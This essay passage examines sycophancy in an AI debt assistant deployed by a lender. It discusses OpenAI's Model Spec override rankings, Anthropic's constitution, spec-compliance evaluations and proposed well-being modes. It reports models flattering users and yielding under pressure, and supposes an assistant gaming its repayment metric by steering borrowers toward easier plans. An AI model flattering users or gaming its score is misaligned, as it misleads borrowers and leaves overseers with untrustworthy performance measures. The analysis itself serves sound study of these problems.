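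One round of testing isn't enough, because the supplier keeps changing the model. Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the tone or style of its Instant models, and at least two also reached companies that build on them. One of the five reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which a lender would probably welcome, but it might not want its debt assistant to become more conversational. Suppliers also change models by mistake. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how much GPT-5.2 reasoned in one ChatGPT setting, and took more than three weeks to fix it. A deployer that reran its test conversations only after announcements would miss accidents like this, so it should also run them on a schedule.

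### People the assistant can call on

The lender also needs clear rules for when to pass a borrower to a person. The assistant could hand over when the borrower asks, when the same question comes up a third time, or when the borrower is about to commit more than a month's income to something the assistant can't assess. Anderson and colleagues recommend escalating in steps, from a gentle nudge to an open challenge to a suggestion of outside help when the stakes are high. At Blood's figure of €5 an inquiry, passing on 1,000 conversations a month would cost about €5,000. The rules will fail if nobody is available to take the calls, or if managers still judge the assistant by its containment rate.

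Someone whose pay doesn't depend on engagement should see the full results of every A/B test, including the measures on which the winning version did worse. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists questions that a deployer could ask its supplier. Has the company tested how sycophantic behaviour affects retention or paid subscriptions? Does it measure accuracy separately from user satisfaction? Does executives' pay depend on user growth or daily messages? A small lender may not get answers from a large AI company, but it can ask its own product team the same questions.

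### What the developers promise

A deployer might hope that the developers' published rules already prevent flattery. OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by who can override them. These are from the October 2025 edition:

| Rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Don't pursue revenue for OpenAI or other language-model companies | Nobody |
| Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant | Nobody |
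| Don't lie, or withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding | The deployer or the user, with an explicit instruction |
| Don't be sycophantic | The deployer or the user, with an explicit instruction |
| Express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does | Either of them, even by implication |
| Point out when a conversation may conflict with the user's long-term goals | Either of them, even by implication |

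OpenAI has revised the document twice since, but its notes on those revisions mention no change to these rankings.

The friendly reply about the café arguably breaks the last four rules, but the lender could override all of them. The ban on pursuing revenue covers only companies that provide language models, so a lender that issues the card could also tell the assistant to promote it. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, but they apply to the lender's conduct and don't change how the model behaves.

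OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI still decides which time is beneficial, and its stated intention doesn't stop a deployer from tuning for engagement.

In Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith give deployers somewhat less freedom than OpenAI does. A deployer may restrict what Claude does for customers but may not turn it against their interests. In its summary, Anthropic describes heuristics for weighing helpfulness to itself, the deployer and the customer. These leave more to the model's judgment than OpenAI's levels do. On paper, an instruction to praise every spending plan would override OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, while Claude would have grounds to resist it. In practice, the lender would more likely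 write "be encouraging", which would give no model grounds to object.

### Do the models follow the rules?

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI tested its own models on 596 prompts it wrote to cover 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied with 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. Guo and Wolfe believe most of the improvement since GPT-4o is real, although the older models were trained on earlier versions of the Spec.

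The test is too coarse to reassure a lender about flattery. It averages fewer than three prompts per point, and they are short and simple, without the sustained pressure that makes models give in. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score, so it may have scored replies like its own too highly. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

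OpenAI says its models can fall short because training lags behind the rules or accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, or because a model gives the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Researchers outside the companies have started to run their own audits, including *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how closely models follow their developers' specifications. The 25-fold difference that Bhalla and Gligorić measured in Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that a stated aim of avoiding flattery doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it. None of this replaces the lender's own tests, which would cover its instructions and borrowers.

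### Who decides what is good for the customer?

A company that stops tuning for approval has to tune for something else, and it may choose its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues try to avoid this in a proposal they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode designed for long-term well-being, and users would decide whether to switch it on. Users could also choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model pushes back, it should briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or change the mode.

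Advocates of tuning for the purpose argue that people increasingly ask chatbots about relationships and hard decisions, where the most welcome reply is often not the most useful one, while companies train the models on judgments made within a single conversation. They cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. Someone who keeps asking whether a date who has stopped replying is just busy may get a comforting answer every time. No single answer looks wrong, but together they may delay an honest assessment for weeks.

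The objection is that well-being is contested, and a company that optimises for it substitutes its judgment for the customer's. Anderson and colleagues accept that this is a real danger, but answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and make the final decision. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Existing rules for chatbots also leave the decision to the user. OpenAI wants the model to briefly note a conflict with the user's long-term goals and then respect the user's decision. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's constitution as telling Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

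The objection is weaker against a debt assistant than against a general chatbot, because the borrower came for help with debt and the lender advertised it, but it still applies. A dashboard that counted only repayments would show a borrower who knowingly chose a holiday over faster repayment as a failure, and an assistant tuned on it might learn to nag. The lender could avoid this by counting a plan as kept when a borrower changes it after seeing the cost. It would then have to check that the assistant hadn't learned to protect its score by talking borrowers into easier plans.

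Some critics would leave the model alone and rely on product features such as warnings and a choice of modes. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep undermining those features. Shah's results weaken that reply somewhat, since one sentence of instructions removed most of the sycophancy in a short factual test, but the instruction that backfired in *SWAY* supports it.

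Anderson and colleagues propose a well-being mode but don't test it, and no one has yet shown that one works. Making the mode optional also creates a problem that their answer to the paternalism objection doesn't solve. The people who turn it on will tend to be those who already want a coach to challenge them, while a borrower looking for encouragement about a café will probably leave it off. The lender could reach that borrower by switching the mode on for everybody, but would then be making the choice that the proposal reserves for users.
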